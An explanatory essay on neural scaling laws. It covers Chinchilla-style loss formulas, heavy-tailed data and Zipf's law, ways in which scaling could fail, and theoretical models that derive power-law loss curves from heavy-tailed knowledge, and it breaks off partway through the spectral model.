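# Do Scaling Laws Come from Heavy-Tailed Data, and Can They Fail?

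## What scaling laws measure, and four ways one could fail

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a neural network's prediction error to its number of adjustable parameters, the amount of training data, and the amount of computation used in training. For language models the relation is unusually regular, with error falling along a smooth curve as these quantities grow by many orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore use small training runs to choose the size of a large one before they pay for it.

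Why the curve has this shape is an open question. The data view holds that the shape comes from the data, because a few items of knowledge are common and an enormous number are rare. There is always something rarer left to learn, and the curve continues for as long as the supply of rarer items lasts. The limit view holds that the slowdowns observers have reported since 2024 reveal a real limit to scaling. To choose between these views, we need to know what the curve measures and what would count as its failure.

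### Loss and perplexity

Language models begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, shows how to score these predictions with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The score for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the score is 1.39. A probability of 0.9 would score 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 would score 4.61. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average score over all the tokens of a text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

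Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a uniform choice among seven tokens.

No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary text. People continue a phrase like "I really like" in many different ways, so even a predictor that assigned every continuation its true probability would have some loss. This is the irreducible loss, or floor. A model's excess loss is its loss minus the floor, which is the part that scaling can remove.

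### Power laws, from Hestness to Chinchilla

A power law is a relation of the form y = c·x^(−α). Multiplying x by ten divides y by 10^α, whatever the starting value of x. On logarithmic axes, the graph is a straight line with slope −α.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu looked for such lines in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took increasingly large subsets of each training set, searched for the best model at each size, and plotted the error against the amount of data. Power laws appeared in every field. They expected exponents of 0.5 or 1 from theory, but the measured ones mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, with word-level language models at the low end. Better architectures moved the line down without making it steeper. They suspected that the structure of each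 problem domain sets the exponent, which is an early form of the data view.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI then focused on language and on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured separate power laws for how loss falls with parameters (exponent 0.076), data (0.095) and well-allocated compute (0.050). These exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss would take about a million times more compute.

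Their formulas had no term for the floor, but they noted that the trends must level off eventually because language is partly unpredictable. They also concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text, though this conclusion did not last.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a model makes as it trains. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for all runs, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70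 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and about a quarter of the training text. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of a large test collection.

The formula they fitted now carries the model's name:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the minimum loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of natural text. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These exponents look much larger than those of Kaplan and colleagues partly because they describe only the loss above E, while the earlier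 ones describe the whole loss.

For Chinchilla, the model-size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Increasing both inputs tenfold lowers the loss to about 1.81 and takes 100 times more compute, since compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations. In the last row of the table, both inputs are ten times larger again, which is far outside the range of the original experiments.

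| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss | Excess loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 0.25 | 6.9 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 0.12 | 6.1 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 0.06 | 5.8 |

The total loss barely changes, but the excess loss halves at each step, so progress looks slow or steady depending on which column one reads.

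These 2022 values apply to one training recipe and one mixture of text, and even for that recipe they need correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions in a published figure and fitted the formula again. They found that the 2022 team had rounded its constants too coarsely and that its fitting program had stopped early. The new fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, and it gives 1.97 and 1.89 for the first two models in the table. It also agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the published constants imply about 70.

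The rule has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%, and that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 under every interpretation. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and developers often train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

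The constants depend on the training data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the same formula to models trained on different collections and found a floor of 1.37 for Cosmopedia, which consists of machine-written textbooks and stories, and 2.40 for RedPajama, which is mostly web text. The numbers also depend on how the developer divides text into tokens, so a loss of 1.9 means little unless the reader knows which text and tokens were used.

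### Heavy tails and Zipf's law

The data view starts from heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare items are individually unlikely but together carry much of the total weight. Word frequencies are the standard example. Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common word occurs with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so the second word should be half as common as the first and the third a third as common. In the Brown Corpus, a sample of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times. "Of" occurs 36,411 times, close to the predicted 34,986, and "and" occurs 28,852 times, about a quarter more than the predicted 23,324.

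The law is named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described it in the 1930s. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) reports that Jean-Baptiste Estoup had published the same observation in 1916 and that the pattern appears in almost all languages.

The tail of rare words matters more here than the most common words. According to *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech*, the most common 0.3% of distinct English words make up half of all running text, and the other 99.7% make up the rest. Under an exact 1/k law, the words ranked 1,001 to 10,000 occur in total about as often as the words ranked 11 to 100, although each is roughly a hundred times rarer. If each word were instead half as common as the one before it, the first ten words would cover 99.9% of all text, and a model that had learned them would gain almost nothing by learning the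 rest.

Real texts follow Zipf's law only approximately. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 English texts, and one version gave an acceptable fit for just over 40% of them. The data view also requires facts, patterns and skills to have a similar distribution. Word counts alone cannot establish this, and knowledge is harder to count than words, which leaves a larger gap in the argument.

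### Four senses of failure

People who say that scaling has failed, or will fail, may mean any of four things: the loss curve bends, the inputs run short, lower loss stops leading to greater ability, or scaling becomes too expensive.

A bend is the strictest of these failures. It occurs when a developer keeps the recipe and the kind of data unchanged, adds parameters and text, and gets a loss above the fitted curve. Ordinary flattening is not a bend, because the formula already includes it. In the table above, the loss falls by 0.12 in the first step and 0.06 in the second, exactly as the formula requires. Detecting a bend requires subtracting the floor and looking at the excess loss. Because the floor is a disputed estimate, a wrong value can create an apparent bend or hide a real one.

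Poor tuning can also look like a bend. When Hestness and colleagues' language models began to drift above their line on the larger training sets, the team increased the batch size (the amount of data processed per adjustment) and the learning rate, which usually closed much of the gap. The formula may also have had the wrong shape from the start. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curvature in their results, so projections from their smallest models differed from those from their largest. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one that combines the two inputs differently. On one large set of training runs, the newer formula's error in predicting larger models was about a third of Chinchilla's, although the two had nearly the same error on the most distant predictions.

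Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their own laws would break. Under their recipe, the amount of training text grew only as about the 0.26 power of compute. The data law therefore allowed the loss to fall only as about the 0.03 power of compute, while the compute law had it falling as the 0.05 power, so the two laws could not both hold indefinitely. Their predictions crossed near a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way in scale. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in the text. The predicted break depended on text growing this slowly, and two years later the Chinchilla recipe made text grow as fast as parameters.

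A shortage of training text leaves the formula intact but limits one of its inputs. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. If that much text does not exist, extra parameters are a poor substitute. With the 2022 constants, a model of unlimited size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.85, worse than the 1.81 of the 700-billion-parameter model in the table.

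Loss can also keep falling without useful ability improving. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility, and added that smooth improvement in the loss might also hide sudden changes in what models can do. The loss gives every token the same weight, so a comma counts as much as the one digit that makes an answer right or wrong. Chinchilla's results illustrate how loosely loss and ability can be linked. On a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, but it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

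Ability can also change for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an acceleration that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, the later stages that teach a pretrained model to solve tasks and act as an assistant, so the pretraining curve does not measure gains from it.

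Scaling can become prohibitively expensive even if the loss keeps following the curve. In the worked example, each halving of the excess loss multiplies the compute required by a hundred. The ten-trillion-parameter model in Hoffmann and colleagues' projection would need about 22,500 times as much compute as Gopher. At some point a developer will decline to pay. That point depends on the price of computing and the value of a further reduction in loss, neither of which appears in the formula.

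Much of the public argument mixes these senses. Raschka is describing the loss when he cites figures that OpenAI published in 2026 to argue that pretraining is not plateauing. Someone who replies that the latest chatbot feels no more useful than the last one is describing a disconnect, and an investor who doubts that the next data centre will pay for itself is worried about cost. All three can be right at once. The data view is also mainly a claim about bends. If the tail of things to learn keeps the same shape, the curve should too. That doesn't guarantee that anyone can find enough text or afford the next step, and a tail of ever rarer items gives some reason to expect each further gain to cost more.

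## The view that scaling laws mirror the data

According to the data view, a scaling law reflects the structure of the training data. In the strongest version of this view, the power-law shape is a property of the dataset, and a model only has to be good enough to reveal it. Architecture still matters, because a better one reaches a given loss with less compute and a very poor one may not follow a power law at all. But any sufficiently general network should follow a power law on a large, natural collection of text or images, because such collections contain patterns to learn at every level of rarity.

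Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a version of this explanation in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* in November 2024. He began with an idea from physics, that adding up many similar random quantities gives a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Processes that work on many scales often produce a distribution that falls off as 1/x instead, as some electrical noise does. Amodei thinks patterns in language may follow a similar distribution. Some words and the basic noun-verb structure turn up everywhere, while the patterns that hold a paragraph together are rarer and more complex. A tiny network learns to put nouns and verbs in the right places but chooses the wrong ones. A slightly larger network writes sensible sentences that do not form a coherent paragraph. If the tail of further patterns is smooth, networks should also improve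 smoothly as they grow. He called the idea that human ideas have such a tail "pure speculation".

Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in April 2025, when the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the training of GPT-4.5 with three of the people who built it. Altman asked him why this kind of learning works, and according to *Language Models and Multiverse* (2025), Selsam answered "compression". A computer that predicts the next token well can store a text in fewer bits, because it can give likely tokens short codes. A lower loss therefore means better compression. Selsam's ideal was Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out, but pretraining approximates it by searching for a short description of what people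 have written.

According to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's notes on the discussion, bigger models compress better when they train for longer because the concepts worth learning are "sort of sparse in the data of the world" and follow a power law. The notes do not name the speaker, but the remark comes soon after Selsam's explanation of compression.

### The argument step by step

Both men gave informal answers to a broad question. The argument behind them has three premises and a conclusion:

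1. Knowledge is heavy-tailed: facts, patterns and skills have the same kind of distribution as words.
2. A general learner acquires common items before rare ones.
3. A larger model, or one that trains on more text, gets further down the tail.
4. The loss therefore falls as a power law for as long as some of the tail remains.

Models learn common patterns before rare ones because training corrects a model each time it predicts badly. A pattern that appears in every sentence produces corrections constantly, while one that appears once in a billion tokens would come up only about 1,400 times in Chinchilla's whole training run. Linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, provably first learn the directions along which the data vary most, at a speed proportional to the variance. The data view assumes that the nonlinear networks used in practice learn in much the same way, which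 is plausible but does not follow from the proof.

More parameters or longer training lets a model reach the rarer items, much as a wider aperture or a longer exposure lets a telescope show fainter stars. The wider aperture collects more light, and the longer exposure averages out more of the noise. Developers have to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training length. Amodei compared scaling to a chemical reaction whose three ingredients are bigger networks, more data and longer training. If a developer increases only one, the others run out and the reaction stops.

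Studies of factual recall support this part of the argument. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall improves with model size and topic frequency. Its explanation is that each fact leaves a signal that grows with how often the fact appears, and a model can recall the fact if the signal exceeds a noise level, which falls as the model grows. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law and the facts are ranked by frequency, the model recalls those above a cut-off and misses those below it. The cut-off moves down the list as a power of the model's size. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) finds the same idea in earlier work on artificial collections of tasks, where scaling helped networks learn tasks that rarely appeared in training.

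Deriving a power law from these premises takes two more assumptions. Learning an item has to lower the loss in proportion to how much that item matters for prediction, and the number of items a model can learn has to grow steadily with its size. If a model ten times larger learns ten times as many items, the extra items are all rarer than the old ones, so each lowers the loss by less.

Amodei's explanation also requires the tail to be smooth, and a heavy tail is not necessarily smooth. If knowledge came in clumps, with many items of similar rarity and then a gap, the loss would drop quickly through each clump and stall at each gap.

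### Why a departure would point elsewhere

On this view, a scaling law cannot break. One clear exception would refute a law of physics, but a scaling curve is closer to a description of how the items in a dataset become rarer as a well-functioning learner works through them. If a developer adds parameters and text of the same kind and the loss comes out above the curve, the developer should look for a fault in the model, the training procedure or the software, because the structure of the text has not changed.

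This reasoning applies only to a bend in the strict sense, which is also what *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* counts as real diminishing returns.

Problems with training have made scaling appear to fail before. In Hestness and colleagues' language models, retuning usually corrected much of the drift from the trend. Amodei recalled cases in which progress seemed to level off because of numerical instability, meaning that the calculations inside the network had become unreliable. Progress resumed once researchers found the fix.

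Faults can also be hard to find. While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers saw what looked like several unrelated errors. They voted on the most likely cause, and according to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), the explanation with the fewest votes was right. A function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used software library, had a rare bug, and fixing it resolved all the major errors. This bug caused crashes and did not bend the loss curve, but it shows that even a capable team can take a long time to find a real fault.

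According to the most complete version of the data view, a developer must meet five conditions before the loss can reflect the structure of the data.

| Condition | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A training goal that rewards every improvement in prediction | Labelling parts of speech needs only a little of the structure in a text |
| Data | Learnable structure at every level of rarity | The patterns are too simple, or give way to noise |
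| Architecture | A network that can represent the structure and stays stable as it grows | Signals explode or fade as they pass through many layers |
| Optimiser | A procedure for adjusting parameters that keeps lowering the loss at large scale | Simple gradient descent makes poor progress on a large model |
| Infrastructure | Hardware, software and settings that work at full size | A bug lets the model see a trace of the token it should predict |

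Next-token prediction meets the first condition unusually well. A model can lower its loss on unseen text only by predicting that text better, and almost anything it learns about the world can help it predict some token.

The heavy tail has to lie in the patterns that help with prediction, because data can look complicated and still contain very little to learn. A long record of flips of a biased coin never repeats itself exactly, but once a model has estimated the bias, there is nothing more to learn that would help predict the next flip, so adding parameters would not improve its predictions.

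The last condition explains why small experiments can mislead. A small model may be unable to exploit a slight leak of the answer, so the bug does no visible harm. A larger model learns to rely on the leak, then fails when it has to predict without it. The developer sees good results at every small size and a collapse at the largest, which looks from the outside like a scaling law breaking.

Even when a developer meets all five conditions, the curve describes progress on the dataset, not progress toward what the developer wants. Ordinary web text contains far more celebrity gossip than advanced mathematics, so a model will learn a lot of gossip before it learns the mathematics. Developers can change that order by changing the mixture of text, but this also changes the curve.

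### How scaling would end

If scaling laws mirror the data, scaling should end in one of two ways. Developers may become unable to build models that keep learning fainter patterns. Rarer patterns produce corrections that are harder to distinguish from the random variation in training, and at some point a model may forget old items as fast as it learns new ones. Alternatively, models may exhaust the structure in the data. This must eventually happen on a fixed dataset, because a large enough model can memorise all of it. With unlimited fresh text from the same source, the power law should continue as long as the source contains rarer patterns to learn.

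A shortage of text doesn't fit neatly into either of these two endings. The source may still have plenty of structure, but the developer has no new samples of it. OpenAI's team described this situation in *gpt 4.5*, a discussion of the GPT-4.5 model. Compute had mostly limited research up to GPT-4, but with GPT-4.5 some kinds of data had become the limit. Selsam estimated that people learn language from perhaps 100,000 to a million times less data than current models need. If so, existing text still contains a great deal of structure that today's methods cannot extract. That fits the data view, but it also means that a developer could reach a practical limit long before the tail ends.

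Amodei's position was less certain than the strongest form of the data view. He thought data might run short but expected companies to get around this with machine-generated text and models trained to reason. He also said that models could stop improving "for a reason we don't understand", perhaps because they would need a new architecture or training method. He said nobody knows how much there is to learn, but guessed that there is no ceiling below human level and that the room for improvement above it depends on the field. He saw a lot of room in biology, where each specialist understands only a small part of the whole, and very little in speech recognition, because a recording can only be so clear.

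### Whether evidence could count against the view

The five conditions make the argument hard to test. In any large training run, some part of the model, optimiser or software is imperfect, so there is always a possible bottleneck to blame for a bend in the curve. If the bend itself is the only evidence for that bottleneck, no result could count against the data view. The claim that a scaling law cannot break would then be true by definition, and it would give a developer no reason to expect the next model to follow the curve.

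The argument avoids this problem if its supporters name the bottleneck and predict what will happen when someone removes it. Hestness and colleagues' retuning is a good example. Developers can also train the same system on artificial data with a known heavy tail. If the loss follows the expected curve on the artificial data but bends on natural text, the text is the more likely cause. If it bends on both, the system is probably at fault. A bend that remained after many such repairs and comparisons would be evidence that the tail in natural text had changed shape or run out. This would still fit the idea that data sets the curve, but it would refute the forecast that the curve will continue.

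Results that are better than expected test this view more strictly, because a bottleneck can explain only why a model does worse than its data allows. If the data limits how fast the loss can fall, no architecture or optimiser should produce a curve steeper than that limit on the same data. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper, which fits this prediction. Supporters weaken the prediction when they allow that the exponent, as well as the height of the curve, may depend on the architecture, because they then need to say how much of the exponent the data determines.

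The most informative test is to measure properties of the data first and use them to predict the exponent. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) tries to do this for models limited by the amount of training text, using two measurable properties of language to predict how their error falls. A wrong prediction would count against that theory even if the loss kept following a power law.

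A good fit to a power law is much weaker evidence, because the data view predicts one but so do other explanations. *Predictable Confabulations* fits its data well, but its explanation combines three power-law assumptions, and the experiment can measure only their combined effect. Errors in one could cancel errors in another. Power laws can also appear without heavy-tailed data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* cites a 2026 study by Barkeshli and colleagues that trained models on random walks (sequences of random steps through a network of points) and found power laws even where the data had no explicit power-law structure.

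## How a heavy tail in the data becomes a power law in the loss

A model that learns items in order from most to least common will keep improving, but its loss won't necessarily follow a power law. The shape of the loss curve depends on the combined weight of the items the model hasn't yet learned, and on how quickly extra parameters, text or compute let it learn more of them. School algebra is enough to calculate both, and researchers have done so for a learner that only memorises, a model that acquires separate skills, and one that fits the main directions of variation in its data.

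### A learner that only memorises

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner whose error could follow a power law with a wide range of exponents. His learner is a lookup table. It receives items one at a time, each with a label (words with their grammatical class, for instance), and stores every pair so that it can return the label if the item comes up again. It never generalises from one item to another, so it has no answer for a new item, and Hutter counts this as one error.

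Suppose that the k-th most common item makes up a fraction p_k of the data, and that the learner has seen D examples. It gets item k wrong if all D examples lacked that item, which has probability (1 − p_k)^D, and the item then comes up next, which has probability p_k. Adding up all the items gives the expected error:

error = sum over all k of p_k × (1 − p_k)^D

The factor (1 − p_k)^D rises from near 0 to near 1 as p_k falls from well above 1/D to well below it. After 1,000 examples, the learner has almost certainly seen an item with a frequency of 1 in 100. It has a 37% chance of having missed an item with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and a 99% chance of having missed one with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. Roughly, the learner has learned only the items more common than 1/D, so its error is about the total frequency of the rarer items.

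Now let the frequencies have a heavy tail, with p_k proportional to k^(−(1+α)) for some α > 0. A larger α means a thinner tail. Zipf's law for words corresponds to α = 0, but frequencies proportional to 1/k add up to infinity over an infinite list, so the derivation needs a steeper tail.

The boundary is the rank n at which the frequency has dropped to about 1/D. There, n^(−(1+α)) is proportional to 1/D, so n is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)).

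The weight beyond rank n is proportional to n^(−α). This follows from comparing it with the weight beyond rank 2n. Each stretch of ranks beyond n corresponds to a stretch that starts twice as far down the list and contains twice as many items. Each item in the second stretch is 2^(−(1+α)) times as common, so that stretch has 2 × 2^(−(1+α)) = 2^(−α) times the weight of the first. Doubling n therefore multiplies the remaining weight by 2^(−α). By the same reasoning, multiplying n by any factor k multiplies the remaining weight by k^(−α).

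Putting the two results together:

error ∝ (D^(1/(1+α)))^(−α) = D^(−α/(1+α))

With α = 0.5, for example, eight times as many examples let the learner memorise four times as many items, which halves its error.

Hutter's result helps explain why Hestness and colleagues measured exponents smaller than the 0.5 or 1 they had expected. Those larger exponents arise when a learner estimates a fixed number of quantities. For instance, the error in a coin's estimated bias is about 1/√D after D flips. Hutter conjectured that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity, in which there are always more new items. In his model, the exponent α/(1+α) can take any value between 0 and 1, depending on the tail.

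He also considered noisy labels. The loss is then the sum of a constant floor, a term that falls as 1/D as the learner averages out the noise, and the same heavy-tailed term as before. The heavy-tailed term falls more slowly than 1/D, so it eventually determines the slope of the excess loss.

Hutter called his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he thought it captured a true reason for scaling with data. Its lookup table has unlimited memory, so the model also leaves out the number of parameters.

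### From items to quanta

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced Hutter's items with quanta. A quantum is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. Their theory rests on three hypotheses:

1. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
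2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which quanta help to predict text follow a power law, with the k-th quantum proportional to k^(−(1+α)).

Suppose each prediction depends on a single quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the prediction from b to a. A model that has learned the n most common quanta has a loss of a on the predictions that depend on them and b on the others. Its excess loss is therefore (b − a) times the total frequency of the unlearned quanta. That total is the same tail as in Hutter's model, so the excess loss is proportional to n^(−α).

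With α = 0.5, the most common quantum accounts for 38% of predictions. The first 100 quanta leave 7.6% of predictions uncovered, and the first 1,000 leave 2.4%. Learning ten times as many quanta therefore reduces the uncovered share to about 32% of its previous value.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many quanta. As long as text and training time are not the limit, n is then proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α).

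For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model must see a fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it. Hutter's learner needed only one, but a network might need hundreds. A higher threshold raises the curve without changing its slope, because the rank of the rarest quantum with enough examples is still proportional to D^(1/(1+α)). The excess loss therefore falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The same exponent applies when a model reads each text only once, if the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

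Adding text lowers the loss less than adding parameters does because the rarer quanta appear so rarely in the text. With α = 0.5, the 400th quantum is only an eighth as common as the 100th, so a developer needs eight times as much text to learn four times as many quanta.

A developer with a larger compute budget has to divide it between parameters and text. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the best division for a simplified network that learns such skills. A model with room for n quanta needs N proportional to n, and enough text to learn the last of them, so D must be proportional to n^(1+α). With less text, some of the capacity stays empty. Additional text would supply examples of quanta that the model has no room for. Compute is proportional to N × D, which gives:

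C ∝ n × n^(1+α) = n^(2+α)

So n is proportional to C^(1/(2+α)), and the excess loss falls as C^(−α/(2+α)). The table applies the three results to α = 0.5.

| What the developer increases | Excess loss falls as | Exponent at α = 0.5 | Left after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, with ample text | N^(−α) | 0.50 | 32% | 4 times |
| Text, with ample parameters | D^(−α/(1+α)) | 0.33 | 46% | 8 times |
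| Compute, divided in the best way | C^(−α/(2+α)) | 0.20 | 63% | 32 times |

The last column shows how the results are related. Halving the excess loss takes four times the parameters and eight times the text, a combined factor of 4 × 8 = 32.

This calculation treats parameters and text as separate limits, and the scarcer one determines how many quanta the model learns. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a joint formula in which parameters and unique text together limit the number of quanta. Under this formula, the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available, and training on the same text again adds no new rare skills.

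The theory predicts how the exponents are related, so it can be wrong even when every curve is a perfect power law. Hoffmann and colleagues published a parameter exponent of 0.34. If that is α, the data exponent should be 0.25, and they measured 0.28. The theory also implies that 100 times more compute leaves 51% of the excess loss, which is close to the halving at each step of the Chinchilla table.

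The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues agrees less well with the theory. Its parameter exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. The theory also predicts that training text should grow as about the 1.34 power of the parameter count, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing both in equal proportion. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to confirm or refute the predicted relation.

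### How sudden gains produce a smooth curve

If a model either has a quantum or lacks it, the loss should fall in steps, but the steps are too small to see. With α = 0.5 and 100 quanta learned, the next quantum helps with about one prediction in 2,650, and learning it removes 0.5% of the excess loss. After 10,000 quanta, the next one removes only 0.005%. In general, after a model has learned n quanta, the next one removes about α/n of the excess loss.

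The steps are not perfectly sharp either. In Nam and colleagues' simplified network, the strength of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, one in each layer. Training changes each number in proportion to the other. Both start close to zero, so at first they barely change. As each grows, the other grows faster, until little error remains and growth slows. Progress on each skill therefore follows an S-shaped curve. Rare skills follow the same curve more slowly, and the k-th skill takes time proportional to k^(1+α) to emerge.

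These curves give another way to find the exponent. If α = 0.5 and a model is about to learn its 100th skill, that skill will remove about α/100, or 0.5%, of the excess loss. The next skill will emerge after about (1+α)/100, or 1.5%, more training. The excess loss therefore falls by a third of a percent for every extra percent of training, which is an exponent of 1/3. The ratio is α/(1+α) at every rank, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

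Michaud and colleagues saw this averaging in small networks trained on 500 artificial subtasks, where the loss on single subtasks dropped abruptly while the average fell smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that abilities might change suddenly even as the loss falls smoothly, and the quantization model explains how. An ability should appear at a particular scale if it depends on one quantum or on several of similar frequency, and improve gradually if it depends on quanta of widely different frequencies.

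### What a thin tail would do

A long list of things to learn produces these curves only if its tail is heavy. If quanta followed the thin-tailed pattern described earlier for words, with each half as common as the one before, the weight beyond the first n would be 2^(−n). Increasing n from 10 to 20 would then cut the remaining weight from 0.1% to about 0.0001%. With the heavy tail at α = 0.5, it falls only from 24% to 17%.

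On logarithmic axes, the heavy-tailed loss is close to a straight line, because each doubling of n multiplies the loss by about 0.71. With the thin tail, each doubling of n squares the remaining fraction, so the curve keeps getting steeper. If parameters limit how many quanta a model can hold, the thin-tailed loss therefore does not follow a power law in parameters.

As data grows, however, the loss follows a power law with an exponent of 1 even when the tail is thin. Each new quantum in the tail is half as common as the last, so learning it takes twice as much text and halves the remaining loss. Hutter proved that the error of his lookup table follows this 1/D curve when the tail is exponentially thin. He also showed that if the list of items is infinite, the error cannot stay below roughly 1/D permanently, however fast the frequencies shrink. Only a finite list can do better, and if its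 items are equally common, the error falls exponentially.

A power law in the amount of data is weak evidence for a heavy tail, because even a very thin tail produces one. The size of the exponent is stronger evidence. In Hutter's model, an exponent well below 1 requires a heavy tail, and the data exponents measured for language models range from below 0.1 to 0.37. A thin tail would also make the loss plunge as parameters increase, but the parameter curves of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues show no such plunge.

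The inferred shape of the tail depends on whether the exponent describes the whole loss or only the excess above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 describes the whole loss. Taken as α, it implies quanta frequencies proportional to k^(−1.076), only slightly steeper than Zipf's law for words. But the theory describes excess loss, so the exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues is the better comparison. It implies k^(−1.34), a much weaker match with word frequencies.

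### Directions instead of quanta

The spectral version replaces separate skills with directions in the data. Photographs stored as lists of pixel values, for example, differ in overall brightness, in whether the top is lighter than the bottom, and in many finer details. Each of these patterns is a direction, and the variance along it measures how much the photographs differ in that respect. The spectrum lists the variances from largest to smallest.

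*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) had already calculated learning curves from a spectrum for kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features of the data. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Maloney, Roberts and Sully examined the spectra of real data and built a model around them. They used small colour images, each made of 3,072 numbers, and Wikipedia text, which they converted into lists of 768 numbers with GPT-2, an early language model. In both cases, from about the tenth direction on, the variance along the kth direction fell roughly as k^(−(1+α)) for a few orders of magnitude.

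They found no gap between a few important directions and many that are only noise. Analysts who simplify a dataset by keeping only its main directions hope to find such a gap so they can decide how many to keep. Without one, adding directions always captures a little more of the variation.

A linear learner on these images would run out of directions after 3,072. Maloney and colleagues passed the images through random combinations followed by a simple nonlinear step, like one layer of an untrained network. Adding more of these nonlinear features extended the power law, but adding linear features did not. The number of features or the number of examples, whichever was smaller, set the number of usable directions. When they solved their model, the power law in the spectrum became a power law in the loss, which they summarised as "power-law in, power-law out". Data without structure produced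 no scaling law, and the loss levelled off once the model or dataset outgrew the power-law part of the spectrum.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, added training time. They use two exponents. The variance along the k-th direction falls as k^(−b), and the contribution of that direction to the correct answer falls as k^(−a). A model that has learned the first n directions is missing the contributions of the rest, and the doubling argument from Hutter's model gives their total as about n^(−(a−1)). The resources then determine n:

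- A model with N features can represent about N directions, so the loss falls as N^(−(a−1)).
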